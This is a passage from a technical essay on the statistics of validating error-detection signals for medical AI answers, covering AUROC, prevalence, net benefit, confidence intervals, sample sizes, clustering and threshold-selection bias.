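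A test set full of errors can make a detector's alerts look far more reliable than they would be in real use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a failure detector on 165 runs by AI agents, 144 of which had failed. Between 97% and 99% of its alerts were right, but the paper warns that these figures overstate how often alerts would be right in a real system. One of its thresholds allowed a 10% false-alarm rate. If 2% of runs failed, at most 17% of alerts at that threshold could be right, even if the detector caught every failure. The candidate answers that Armstrong and colleagues scored have the same problem, since three of every four were wrong by design. At their threshold of zero, 85% of flags were right, but this would fall to about 18% if 10% of answers were wrong.

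### Why AUROC cannot justify deployment

Meeting a minimum AUROC does not guarantee that a signal is good enough to use. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which tests error detectors for models that describe medical images, uses 0.75 as a reference point, but says this figure has not been clinically validated and that clinical use needs a fixed threshold. It also suggests that its best detector, with AUROCs of at least 0.79, would probably have an acceptable share of correct flags at a threshold that catches 80% of errors. Whether that is true depends on the prevalence of errors. In the two-curve model, with an AUROC of 0.79 and 10% of answers wrong, about 19% of the flags at that threshold would be correct.

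Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that no minimum AUROC makes a model useful, because AUROC does not account for how harmful each kind of mistake is. They still recommend reporting AUROC as a measure of ranking, along with a plot of the scores for each outcome, which would show the overlap directly.

Even if everyone agreed on the harms, two signals with the same AUROC could have very different false-alarm rates at the threshold the hospital needs. Suppose the AUROC is 0.75 and the hospital wants to catch 90% of errors. If the scores of wrong and correct answers are equally spread out, the hospital must flag 63% of correct answers. If the wrong answers' scores are twice as spread out, because the probe clearly separates some mistakes but scores others like correct answers, it must flag 85%. If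 they are half as spread out, it must flag 45%. The widely spread signal is the worst of the three for this hospital, but it would be better than the equal-spread one for a hospital that limited false alarms to 5% of correct answers, because it would catch 47% of errors instead of 24%.

Collecting more data does not reduce the overlap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers. With about 21,000 answers, Vankadaru and colleagues could place Llama's AUROC between 0.857 and 0.868 with 95% confidence, but the two score distributions still overlapped. Landsheer (2018), in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, explains that a larger sample reduces uncertainty about a population's average score, but a patient whose score is equally common among the sick and the healthy remains just as hard to diagnose.

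Extra training data can move the curves apart, but often only slightly. A 2023 update to the heart disease score that Hingorani discusses used genetic data from more than 269,000 patients and over a million other people, and it raised the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate from 11% to 14%. Correctness probes seem to reach their limit much sooner, as the trivia probe did after a few thousand questions. To reduce the overlap, developers usually need different information, which they can get by probing a better token, adding another signal or training the model to make its errors easier to detect. Alkiek and colleagues used this kind of training, and in the two-curve model their gain in AUROC would cut the false-alarm rate at 90% detection from 68% to 45%.

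### Setting the threshold from costs

Every threshold trades missed errors against needless reviews, so someone has to decide how many needless reviews, R, are as bad as one missed error. R depends on what happens to a patient who gets a wrong answer and on what a clinician would otherwise do with the review time, not on the probe.

Medical statisticians combine the two kinds of mistake in a measure called net benefit, which Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare to profit. Errors caught are the income, needless reviews are the expense, and R sets the exchange rate between them. In the terms used here,

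net benefit = Dπ − F(1 − π) / R.

A signal is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of the two policies that need no signal, reviewing nothing and reviewing everything. In the example with an AUROC of 0.75 and 100 wrong answers, the totals per 1,000 answers are:

- Review nothing: 0.
- Review the flagged answers: 90 − 565/R.
- Review everything: 100 − 900/R.

If a missed error is R times as bad as a needless review, using the signal is better than reviewing nothing when 565/R is less than 90, or R is above about 6.3. It is better than reviewing everything when the 335 needless reviews it saves outweigh the ten errors it misses, which requires R to be below 33.5. A hospital that considers a missed error 50 times as bad as a needless review should therefore have clinicians read every answer rather than use this threshold.

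At the lower limit, where R is 6.3, a review is worthwhile if the chance of an error is at least 1 in 7.3, or 14%, which is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. At the upper limit, where R is 33.5, a review is worthwhile if the chance is at least 2.9%, which is the error rate among released answers. Between these limits, the signal helps because flagged answers are risky enough to justify a review and released answers are not.

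At R = 20 the signal passes both tests, but the gain over reviewing everything is modest. Per 1,000 answers, it saves 335 reviews but misses ten errors, which are as bad as 200 reviews, so the hospital's net gain is equal to 135 reviews. With an AUROC of 0.95, the net gain would be 567. Both figures assume that clinicians spot every error they review. If they spot only 80%, the range of R in which the weaker signal is worthwhile shifts to between about 7.8 and 42.

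When only 2% of answers are wrong, the same threshold is worthwhile only if R is between about 34 and 182. A hospital with R = 20 would now do better to review nothing than to keep using it. It would do better still to lower the threshold. The best rule is to flag an answer whenever its chance of being wrong is at least 1/(1 + R), and in the two-curve model this puts the threshold at

t = d/2 + ln[Rπ / (1 − π)] / d

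standard deviations above the average wrong answer. With R = 20 and 10% of answers wrong, this catches 91% of errors, so the original target of 90% was about right. With 2% wrong, the best threshold catches only 32% of errors and flags 8% of correct answers. That sounds like a worse system, but most of the errors it misses would take more reviewing to find than the hospital thinks they are worth.

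By the same formula, a hospital that insists on catching 90% of errors treats a miss as about 19 times as bad as a needless review when 10% of answers are wrong, and as about 106 times as bad when 2% are, even though nobody's view of the harm has changed. This is why Van Calster and colleagues object to statements such as "we need at least 90% sensitivity". They also object to the common default of choosing the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the two-curve model, that threshold lies halfway between the averages and is right only if R equals the number of correct answers per wrong one.

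Technical papers usually recommend thresholds without accounting for the consequences of missed errors and false flags. *HALP* (2026), a study of probes for models that process images, recommends one range of scores for safety-critical use and another for a balanced deployment. In the balanced range, 48% to 57% of flags are correct and the probe catches 57% to 71% of errors. Whether that is balanced depends on R, and the share of correct flags will change with the prevalence of errors.

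R is hard to agree on, but clinicians can be asked about it in concrete terms. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would perform no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. Nine of the ten would be unnecessary, so for this doctor a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. The equivalent question here is how many AI answers a clinician would check to find one that is wrong. People will disagree, so it makes sense to test a range of values. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* tests values of R from about 2.3 to 19 for a model that can send breast samples to an expert. If the signal is better than both simple policies over the whole range, people do not need to agree on an exact value within it.

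Some errors also do more harm than others. According to the endoscopy benchmark, a mistake about a polyp could lead directly to harmful treatment, while naming the wrong anatomical landmark is less immediately dangerous. A hospital could use a lower R for general background questions than for questions about drug doses. It would then have to measure the signal separately for each group, with fewer wrong answers in each.

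### Coverage against error

Many hospitals will be limited by how many answers their staff can review. If clinicians can check only 200 of the 1,000 answers in the original example, they will catch about 50 of the 100 errors by using the signal with an AUROC of 0.75 to choose which answers to check, compared with 20 by choosing at random. The error rate among the 800 released answers is then 6.3%. To lower it further, the system has to release fewer answers.

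In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) measured this trade-off for two models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and the Arabic-focused Jais. The confidence score was the gap between the scores of the two most likely options, which comes from the models' output rather than their hidden states. The trade-off works the same way for any score. The table shows each model's error rate when it answered all the questions, and when it answered only the 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% it was most confident about.

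| Model and language | AUROC | All | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.734 | 43.9% | 38.6% | 30.8% | 21.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.646 | 57.0% | 53.7% | 49.3% | 44.3% | 35.4% |
| Jais, English | 0.600 | 63.1% | 61.5% | 59.0% | 55.1% | 44.8% |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.579 | 69.2% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 63.4% | 54.3% |

Answering only the most confident fifth of the English questions cut Qwen's error rate from 43.9% to 9.8%. This is better than the two-curve model would predict from the AUROC (about 17%), so Qwen's highest scores were unusually reliable. But the price was high. Of the 2,816 answers, the system would release about 563 and withhold about 1,070 that were correct, or two-thirds of all the correct answers. About 55 of the released answers would still be wrong. For Jais in Arabic, even the most confident fifth were wrong more often than right. (The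 English and Arabic questions came from different exams, so the gap between the languages may have little to do with language.)

Overlap reduces the share of answers a system can release most sharply when the error target is strict. In the example with 10% of answers wrong, a hospital might want no more than 1% of released answers to be wrong. In the two-curve model, a signal with an AUROC of 0.95 could meet this target while releasing about 74% of answers, but a signal with an AUROC of 0.75 could release only about 4%. Those few answers would be the ones with the highest scores, where the bell-curve assumption is least reliable and a few high-scoring wrong answers could push the error rate well above 1%.

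### A middle band

When the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlap, the system could release answers with high scores, reject those with low scores, and call the rest uncertain. Doctors already treat some borderline test results this way, and Landsheer compares three methods of choosing the limits of the uncertain range.

The most common method sets the limits so that only a small share of each group, usually 5%, ends up on the wrong side. For an iron-deficiency test with an AUROC of 0.78, this left 72.4% of patients unclassified. Another method sets the limits according to how certain the doctor needs to be after the test. The third sets aside only the scores near the point where the two curves cross, where a decision is little better than chance. On a stronger test for carriers of a muscle disease, with an AUROC of 0.87, the three methods left 53%, 42% and 20% of people unclassified.

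Applied to the 1,000 answers with an AUROC of 0.75, the 5% method would call about 705 of them uncertain. It would release about 225, of which 5 would be wrong, and reject about 70, of which only about 25 would be wrong. The 5% limits can also mislead, because the uncertain band removes most of the wrong answers from the count. Of the 30 wrong answers that the system did decide on, it would release 5, or 17%. Landsheer found the same effect in the muscle-disease data, where limits set at 95% gave rates of 86% and 93% among the people who received a decision. The narrower band around the crossing point avoids some of these problems, but using that point assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally likely and equally harmful, and neither assumption holds for most medical questions.

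A band is useful only if the system can handle the answers in it differently. If uncertain answers go to the same clinician as rejected ones, the hospital has one threshold, at the top of the band, and about 775 answers to review. The band helps when there is a check to try first that takes less work than clinician review, such as asking the model again or comparing its answer with a clinical guideline. That check has to catch errors that the first signal misses, rather than give high scores to the same confident mistakes.

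## How many wrong answers are needed to measure a signal

A hospital never knows a signal's true detection rate. It estimates the rate from labelled answers, and when few of those are wrong, the estimate can be far off. Suppose a team labels 200 answers, finds 20 wrong ones, and sees that the signal flagged 18 of them. The measured detection rate is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated studies.)

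The signal may therefore miss anywhere from one error in a hundred to almost one in three. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and the signal also flags 565 correct ones. The share of released answers that are wrong would then be about 0.4% at the top of the interval and 8.6% at the bottom.

Labelling more correct answers does not narrow this interval, because the detection rate is calculated from wrong answers only. If the team had labelled 10,000 answers and still found only 20 errors, the interval would be the same. AUROC uses both correct and wrong answers, but adding correct answers barely narrows its interval. With 200 answers, of which 20 are wrong, a measured AUROC of 0.75 has an interval of about 0.64 to 0.86. Raising the number of correct answers from 180 to 9,980 reduces its width only from 0.225 to 0.213.

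The table shows how slowly the uncertainty falls when the signal flags 90% of the wrong answers in the sample.

| Wrong answers | Flagged | Exact 95% interval | Questions needed if 10% are wrong | If 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% | 500 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 94% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
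| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% | 5,000 | 25,000 |

### Intervals that are too narrow

Many evaluations use a simpler interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the signal flags 18 of 20 wrong answers, this interval is 77% to 103%. If it flags all 20, the interval is 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 20 answers can prove the signal never misses. The exact interval for 20 out of 20 is 83% to 100%.

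Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated evaluations whose true answers they knew. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller evaluations did worse. The plain bootstrap, which redraws the data many times and looks at how much the result varies, also gave intervals that were too narrow. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

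[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Both intervals are about 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20, though the exact interval is a little wider because it is conservative.

The sample size, n, for a detection rate is the number of wrong answers, so an evaluation with many questions can still have a small n. If 2% of the answers in a 2,000-question evaluation are wrong, n is 40.

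### Formulas for planning a study

*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the sample size a study needs. The formulas are for models that predict patients' outcomes, and the table below restates them in the terms used here, with N as the number of questions. D is the expected detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and π the error prevalence. V is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, E is the released-answer error rate and C is coverage. SE is the target standard error, which is the desired width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92.

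| Quantity to measure | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | N = D(1 − D) / (SE² × π) |
| False-alarm rate | N = F(1 − F) / (SE² × (1 − π)) |
| Share of flags that are wrong answers | N = V²(1 − V) / (SE² × π × D) |
| Released-answer error rate | N = E(1 − E) / (SE² × C) |

Suppose a team expects a detection rate of 0.90 and wants an interval 0.10 wide, or about five percentage points either way. SE is then 0.0255, so the team needs D(1 − D)/SE², or about 138, wrong answers. Finding that many takes about 1,380 questions if 10% of answers are wrong and 6,900 if 2% are. If a clinician needs five minutes to grade each answer, grading takes 115 hours in the first case and 575 in the second. Halving the width of the interval would quadruple the wrong answers, questions and hours needed.

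Measuring the false-alarm rate takes far less data. The signal with an AUROC of 0.75 flags 62.8% of correct answers, and estimating that rate with an interval of the same width takes about 360 correct answers. Any study large enough to measure the detection rate will have more correct answers than that.

An interval width of 0.10 is too wide for small proportions. In the example where 14% of flags are wrong answers, the formula gives a sample of only about 280 questions, but the interval would run from 9% to 19%, and a clinician might have to read from 5 to 11 flagged answers to find an error. Narrowing the interval to four percentage points takes about 1,740 questions. The error rate among released answers is usually even smaller, and for that rate a hospital mostly needs an upper limit, which requires a different calculation.

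The formula for the detection rate, D, also requires a guess at D itself. The study needs 246 wrong answers if D turns out to be 0.80 instead of 0.90, and 384 if it is 0.50. A cautious team plans for the lowest rate it considers plausible.

The formula becomes unreliable when the detection rate is near 100%, because it uses the same bell-curve approximation that Bowyer and colleagues criticise. Whittle and colleagues apply it to a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will get worse. At one threshold the expected detection rate is 98.8%, and for an interval 10 percentage points wide the formula gives a sample size of 42 patients, 19 of whom get worse. The model would most likely flag all 19, and the exact interval would then be 82% to 100%, almost twice as wide as planned. Whittle and colleagues expect other requirements to push the total far higher in practice, but a team that only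 wants a detection rate should check its plan against exact intervals.

The number of errors in a sample also varies by chance. With a 10% error rate, a sample of 1,380 answers could contain 120 wrong answers instead of the expected 138. The team can avoid a shortfall by setting the number of wrong answers in advance and labelling answers in random order until it reaches that number.

### Calibration, AUROC and net benefit

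A signal that reports a probability has to meet more requirements. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) proposes four sample size calculations, and the study should be as large as the largest result. The "event" in these formulas is a wrong answer here, so the signal has to output the predicted chance that an answer is wrong.

The first calculation concerns the ratio of the errors observed to the errors predicted, which should be 1. The number of questions is

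N = (1 − π) / (π × SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm. With an SE of 0.1, the interval around a ratio of 1 is 0.82 to 1.22. This takes 900 questions if 10% of answers are wrong and 4,900 if 2% are, which is 90 or 98 wrong answers.

The ratio can be perfect even if the signal is overconfident at both ends, so the second calculation concerns the calibration slope. To find it, researchers convert each predicted chance p into log odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on L. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. For a well-calibrated signal,

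N = a / [SE² × (ac − b²)],

where a, b and c are the averages of p(1 − p), Lp(1 − p) and L²p(1 − p) over the answers. If the predictions are all close together, ac − b² is close to zero and N becomes enormous. In the two-curve model with 10% of answers wrong, an interval 0.3 wide takes about 2,550 questions for a signal with an AUROC of 0.75. For one with an AUROC of 0.58, like the probe on Meditron's licensing-exam answers, it takes more than 23,000.

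The third calculation is for AUROC, here written A. Its standard error is the square root of

A(1 − A) × [1 + (N/2 − 1)(1 − A)/(2 − A) + (N/2 − 1)A/(1 + A)] / [N²π(1 − π)].

This gives the interval of 0.64 to 0.86 in the small study. To get an interval 0.10 wide around 0.75, the team needs about 1,000 questions if 10% of answers are wrong, or about 4,600 if 2% are. Both samples would contain 90 to 100 wrong answers.

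The last is for net benefit, divided by π so that a perfect signal scores 1. If a missed error is as bad as R needless reviews, and w stands for (1 − π)/(πR), then

N = [D(1 − D)/π + w²F(1 − F)/(1 − π) + w²F²/(π(1 − π))] / SE².

For the signal with an AUROC of 0.75, with 10% of answers wrong and R = 20, an interval 0.2 wide needs about 710 questions. But this signal scores 0.62 and reviewing every answer scores 0.55, so the interval would include the score for reviewing every answer. Comparing the two policies directly on the same answers would need about 1,900 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the signal is better. It needs that many because the policies differ only on released answers, and only about one answer in a hundred is a released error.

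Riley and colleagues calculate the sample sizes needed to evaluate the COVID-19 model mentioned above, for which 43% of patients have the event. Measuring the calibration slope required 949 patients (408 events), measuring AUROC required 347 (149 events), and measuring net benefit at one threshold required 407 (175 events). To show the effect of too small a sample, they also simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, with a model whose predictions were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the measured risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies.

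### Why 100 events is a poor rule

Researchers often aim for at least 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each. Snell, Archer and colleagues tested this advice by simulation in *External validation of clinical prediction models* (2021). For a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg, 100 events gave an AUROC interval 0.09 wide, which is good enough for most purposes. But the interval for the calibration slope was 0.46 wide, and with 200 events it was still 0.33. Narrowing it to 0.2 took 531 events among 2,430 patients.

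The rule fails because precision also depends on how common the event is and how widely the predictions are spread. When the predictions were close together, the slope's interval was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events. This is a concern for calibrating a correctness signal, because a weak signal, once calibrated, gives most answers nearly the same chance of being wrong.

Snell and colleagues recommend simulating the planned study instead. The team running it specifies the expected distribution and calibration of the predictions. A computer then generates a validation set of a chosen size, draws the outcomes at random and calculates every measure with its interval. The team repeats this several hundred times, averages the interval widths, and changes the size until every average is small enough. For a correctness signal, the team could draw scores from a pilot study instead of assuming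 bell curves, and could include clusters of related questions. Simulation is safer than a rule of thumb mainly because the team has to state its assumptions and can test what happens if they are wrong. In the blood-clot example, moving to a population with fewer cases raised the requirement from 2,430 patients to 3,156, although the number of events fell from 531 to 400.

### Better models have fewer errors to study

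*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 model configurations on all 1,273 MedQA test questions in October 2026. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, answered 96.86% correctly and made 40 errors. If a signal flagged 36 of them, the confidence interval for its detection rate would be 76% to 97%. Finding 138 errors would take about 4,400 questions of the same kind, more than three times as many as the test contains.

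The same study needs far fewer questions with a weaker model. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, got 67.5% of the same questions right, so it would produce 138 errors in about 425 questions. Most published probes come from models of about this size, so those studies had plenty of errors to work with. A hospital that wants a better model will have fewer. Openly published models, the only ones a hospital can probe for itself, now make few errors too. Freyer and colleagues counted 58 failures for Qwen3.8-27B at its highest reasoning setting.

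Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard no longer adds new models because scores have saturated. Some of the remaining errors may be faults in the answer key. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared twelve models and found 12 of the test's 1,273 questions that every model got wrong. If a model got 40 questions wrong in total, those 12 would be 30% of its errors.

The stronger model harms fewer patients even without a signal, so this is not a reason to choose the weaker one. But if the stronger model's maker advertises a 90% detection rate, the buyer should ask how many errors that figure is based on.

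### Harder questions

The easiest way to get more errors is to ask harder questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models 2,576 medical exam questions, first with the answer options and then without them. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, so the same questions produced almost three times as many errors. Even the least affected model's accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points.

Errors on harder questions, however, may differ in kind from those the model makes in use. Picking the wrong option and failing to recall a drug's name are different failures, and a signal may detect one more easily than the other. In Li, Ma and Wang's cybersecurity tests, the hidden states of the same Qwen model predicted correctness much better on open questions than on multiple choice. The tasks differed in more than format, but a gap like that would make a detection rate measured on one misleading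 for the other. Harder questions are useful for finding which kinds of mistake a signal misses, but to estimate its detection rate in use, the team still needs errors from the questions people will ask.

### Oversampling likely errors

A team can instead keep the real questions and label more of the answers that are likely to be wrong. It then has to weight each labelled answer by the number of answers it represents, because the labelled sample no longer has the same mix as the full set of answers.

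Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The signal flags 2,000 answers, including 160 of the errors, so its true detection rate is 80%. The team can label 2,000 answers. If it picks them at random, they would include about 40 errors, and the team could estimate the detection rate to within about 12 percentage points.

Now suppose the team labels 1,000 flagged answers and 1,000 released ones, because errors are more common among flagged answers. It finds about 85 errors, 80 of them flagged. The raw detection rate is 94%, which is far too high. Each flagged answer represents two answers and each released answer represents eight, so the weighted rate is 160/(160 + 40), or 80%. This estimate is correct on average, but its margin of error is about 14 points, slightly worse than with the random sample, even though the team found twice as many errors. The margin is wide because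 the estimate of missed errors depends on five answers, each counted eight times.

Oversampling works better when the hint comes from somewhere other than the signal. Suppose a language model checks all 10,000 answers and marks 300 as doubtful, and these include 180 of the 200 errors. Clinicians then label all 300, plus a random 1,000 of the other 9,700. They find about 182 errors, two of which count 9.7 times each. The number of equally weighted errors this is worth is

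(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which comes to about 107, for a margin of under eight points. A purely random sample would need about 5,350 labels to do as well, compared with 1,300 here. The random 1,000 are essential, though. Without them the study would describe only the errors that the language model can spot, and those may be the ones that the signal can spot too.

### Cheap labels with an expert correction

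The team can also use the language model's labels directly and correct the resulting estimate with expert grades. The language model grades every answer, and experts grade a random subset. To estimate the error prevalence, the team takes the share of all answers that the language model marks wrong, adds the share of the subset that experts mark wrong, and subtracts the share of the subset that the language model marks wrong. To estimate the detection rate, the team uses the same method to estimate the share of all answers that are both flagged and wrong, then divides it by the error prevalence.

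How much this saves depends on how often the two graders disagree. Suppose the language model grades 10,000 answers, experts grade 500, and they disagree on 3%. If 10% of answers are wrong, adding the model's grades to the experts' cuts the margin of error on the estimated share of wrong answers from 2.6 percentage points to 1.6. If only 2% are wrong, adding them raises the margin from 1.2 to 1.6, because disagreements are more common than errors. Giving the model's grades less weight avoids this, but then they add little.

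A small check cannot settle whether a grader is good enough. Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 5 to grade free-text answers and had one expert, a veterinarian, review 50 of its verdicts. The expert agreed with all 25 rejections and 24 of the 25 acceptances, and did not dispute the last one. This is reassuring for their experiment, in which half the answers were wrong. But the confidence interval for 24 out of 25 runs from 80% to nearly 100%, and if even 1% of the accepted answers were wrong, a study of a model with a 2% error rate would miss about half of the errors.

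### Several answers from one question or patient

The formulas so far assume that each wrong answer is a separate piece of evidence. That is not true if the team samples several answers to each question, rewords the same question, or asks ten questions about one patient. The standard adjustment is the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same cluster. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For a detection rate, only wrong answers count, and ρ measures how similarly the signal treats two wrong answers from the same patient. If 138 wrong answers come from 46 patients, three each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2. The study has as much information as 69 independent errors, and to reach the planned precision the team must find 276.

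A score computed before the model starts its answer is identical every time the model gets the same prompt, so ρ is 1, its maximum. Ten wrong answers to one question then provide only as much evidence about the detection rate as one wrong answer.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured these effects in accuracy scores. One test used school mathematics problems made from templates by changing details such as the numbers, and ρ was about 0.74. The standard deviation of the score from draw to draw was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with 100 problems from only 10 templates. Going from 5 to 10 problems per template would reduce the variation by only about 2%. In a test of programming tasks, ρ between tasks from the same software project was only 0.037, but taking 20 tasks from each of two projects still made the score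 about 25% more variable than choosing 40 tasks at random. By the same logic, a medical study gains more from adding a new patient than from adding another question about an existing patient.

To calculate an interval for clustered data, a team can resample by question or by patient. To resample by patient, for example, it draws patients at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original study, keeping each patient's answers together. It then recomputes the detection rate and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Freyer and colleagues resampled whole questions 10,000 times when comparing models, so that every model's answer to a question stayed in the same draw.

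Resampling fails when there are few clusters. In Qiu's tests, nominal 95% intervals from resampling contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one. One remedy is to estimate ρ from earlier results on at least 15 clusters, then multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For accuracy on a single attempt, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. A study of 1,000 answers from two hospitals has the same weakness, because it can measure the signal in those two hospitals but provides almost no information about how much hospitals differ.

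### Subgroups

A signal that detects 90% of wrong answers overall can detect a much smaller share of those about children or drug doses, or those to questions in Spanish. To measure each group as precisely as the whole, a team needs 138 wrong answers from each. For ten medical specialties, with 2% of answers wrong, that takes 69,000 questions. To compare two groups, a study needs about 200 wrong answers from each to have an 80% chance of finding a difference between detection rates of 90% and 80%.

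Real subgroup samples are often tiny. *HealMed* (2026) tests medical question answering in nine languages, and on one set of questions Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 82.67% and 96%, depending on the language. The scores differ by multiples of 1.33 points, which implies 75 questions and between 3 and 13 errors per language. If a signal caught all three errors in one of the highest-scoring languages, the exact confidence interval for its detection rate would be 29% to 100%. If it caught all 13 in the lowest-scoring language, the interval would be 75% to 100%.

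Looking at many small groups also produces false alarms about the signal itself. Suppose the true detection rate is 90% in each of ten specialties, and the study has 20 wrong answers from each. There is about a 36% chance that at least one specialty will show a rate of 75% or less. A team that sees such a result might spend months fixing a problem that does not exist, or dismiss a real problem as bad luck.

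The practical approach is to choose a few groups before the study, based on where a missed error would do most harm, and to collect extra questions for those. For the rest, the team can publish the counts with their intervals, or use a statistical model that moves each group's estimate towards the average. The model makes estimates for small groups less erratic, but it moves them further when a group has fewer errors, so a rare group in which the signal fails will look much like the others.

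## The bias from choosing a threshold on a small sample

The confidence intervals given so far for a detection rate assume that the team fixed the threshold before looking at the labelled answers. Many teams instead use the same answers to choose the threshold and to report how well it works. This makes the measured detection rate too high on average, and the usual confidence interval doesn't allow for that. The interval shows only the approximate size of the random error, which makes the rate too high in some studies and too low in others.

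Suppose a team wants to catch 90% of errors and has 20 wrong answers. It sorts them by score and sets the threshold just above the 18th lowest, so the measured detection rate is 90%. The next wrong answer's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 21 gaps around the 20 scores (counting both ends), and 18 of those gaps are below the threshold. The detection rate on new answers is therefore 18/21 on average, or 86%, and there is about a one-in-five chance that it is below 80%. With 100 wrong answers and a threshold just above the 90th lowest, the average is 90/101, or 89%.

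The bias is usually larger when the team searches for the threshold that looks best. The most common criterion is the Youden index, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. If a score is unrelated to correctness, the two true rates are equal at every threshold. But in a sample of 20 wrong and 180 correct answers, chance will separate the measured rates at some thresholds, and the team will pick the one with the highest index. The detection rate there will exceed the false-alarm rate by about 14 percentage points on average. With ten times as many answers, the gap will still be about 5 points. Chance similarly inflates the measured index of a score that does help detect wrong answers.

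### The size of the bias in real data

The clearest measurement of this bias comes from depression screening. The PHQ-9 has nine questions and a total score from 0 to 27, and people who score at or above a cut-off go on to a clinical assessment. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 (10%) had major depression. They treated these participants as the whole population. In that population, the cut-off with the highest Youden index was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%.

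They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and chose a cut-off for each sample using the same index. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the average results were from the population's values at a cut-off of 8.

| People per sample | Cases, on average | Sensitivity, chosen cut-off | Specificity, chosen cut-off | Sensitivity, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
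| 200 | 20 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 500 | 50 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Fixing the cut-off in advance removed nearly all of the bias, even in the smallest samples. Choosing it from each sample instead biased sensitivity much more than specificity, partly because there were so few cases.

The chosen cut-offs also varied widely. In samples of 100 people they ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of the samples gave a cut-off of 8. In samples of 1,000 they ranged from 5 to 11, and 33% gave 8. Even when the chosen cut-off was 8, its estimated sensitivity was too high on average, presumably because 8 was more likely to be chosen in samples where it performed well by chance.

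If anything, the table understates the bias. In samples of 100, the reported sensitivity and specificity combined were 7.0 points higher than the best cut-off would achieve in the population. Most samples produced a worse cut-off than that, so their reported results were even further above what their own cut-offs would achieve.

In any one small study, random error is still larger than the bias. With 10 cases and a fixed cut-off, the standard error of a sensitivity of 80% is about 13 points, twice the bias. But combining studies tends to reduce the random error without reducing the bias. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of about 20 cases, in which 76% of the studies arrived at a cut-off other than the standard one. Researchers often attribute such differences to the kind of patients they studied. However, the cut-offs in the resampled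 studies varied widely even though all the data came from one population, so chance alone can produce a wide spread. Chance may also explain some of the variation in best cut-offs that Mishra and colleagues found across writing styles.

Medical papers still report results this way. *Development and validation of a predictive model for severe radiation-induced esophagitis* used the Youden index to choose a risk threshold of 13% and reports a sensitivity of 94.1% (16 of 17 cases), apparently in the same 105 patients. The exact confidence interval for that sensitivity extends down to 71%, even before accounting for how the threshold was chosen. The paper acknowledges that external validation is needed.

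A correctness signal should show a bias of the same order. If 10% of answers are wrong, a pilot set of 200 contains 20 errors, like the second row of the table. But the bias could be larger for a probe, for three reasons. The PHQ-9 has only 28 possible totals, while a probe gives almost every answer its own score, which leaves more thresholds to search. Medical probes also tend to separate the two groups less well than the PHQ-9 does, which makes the best threshold harder to locate. Finally, the PHQ-9 was not fitted to the people in these samples, whereas a developer fits a probe's weights and often picks several of its settings using the same few answers.

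### Choosing the layer and other settings

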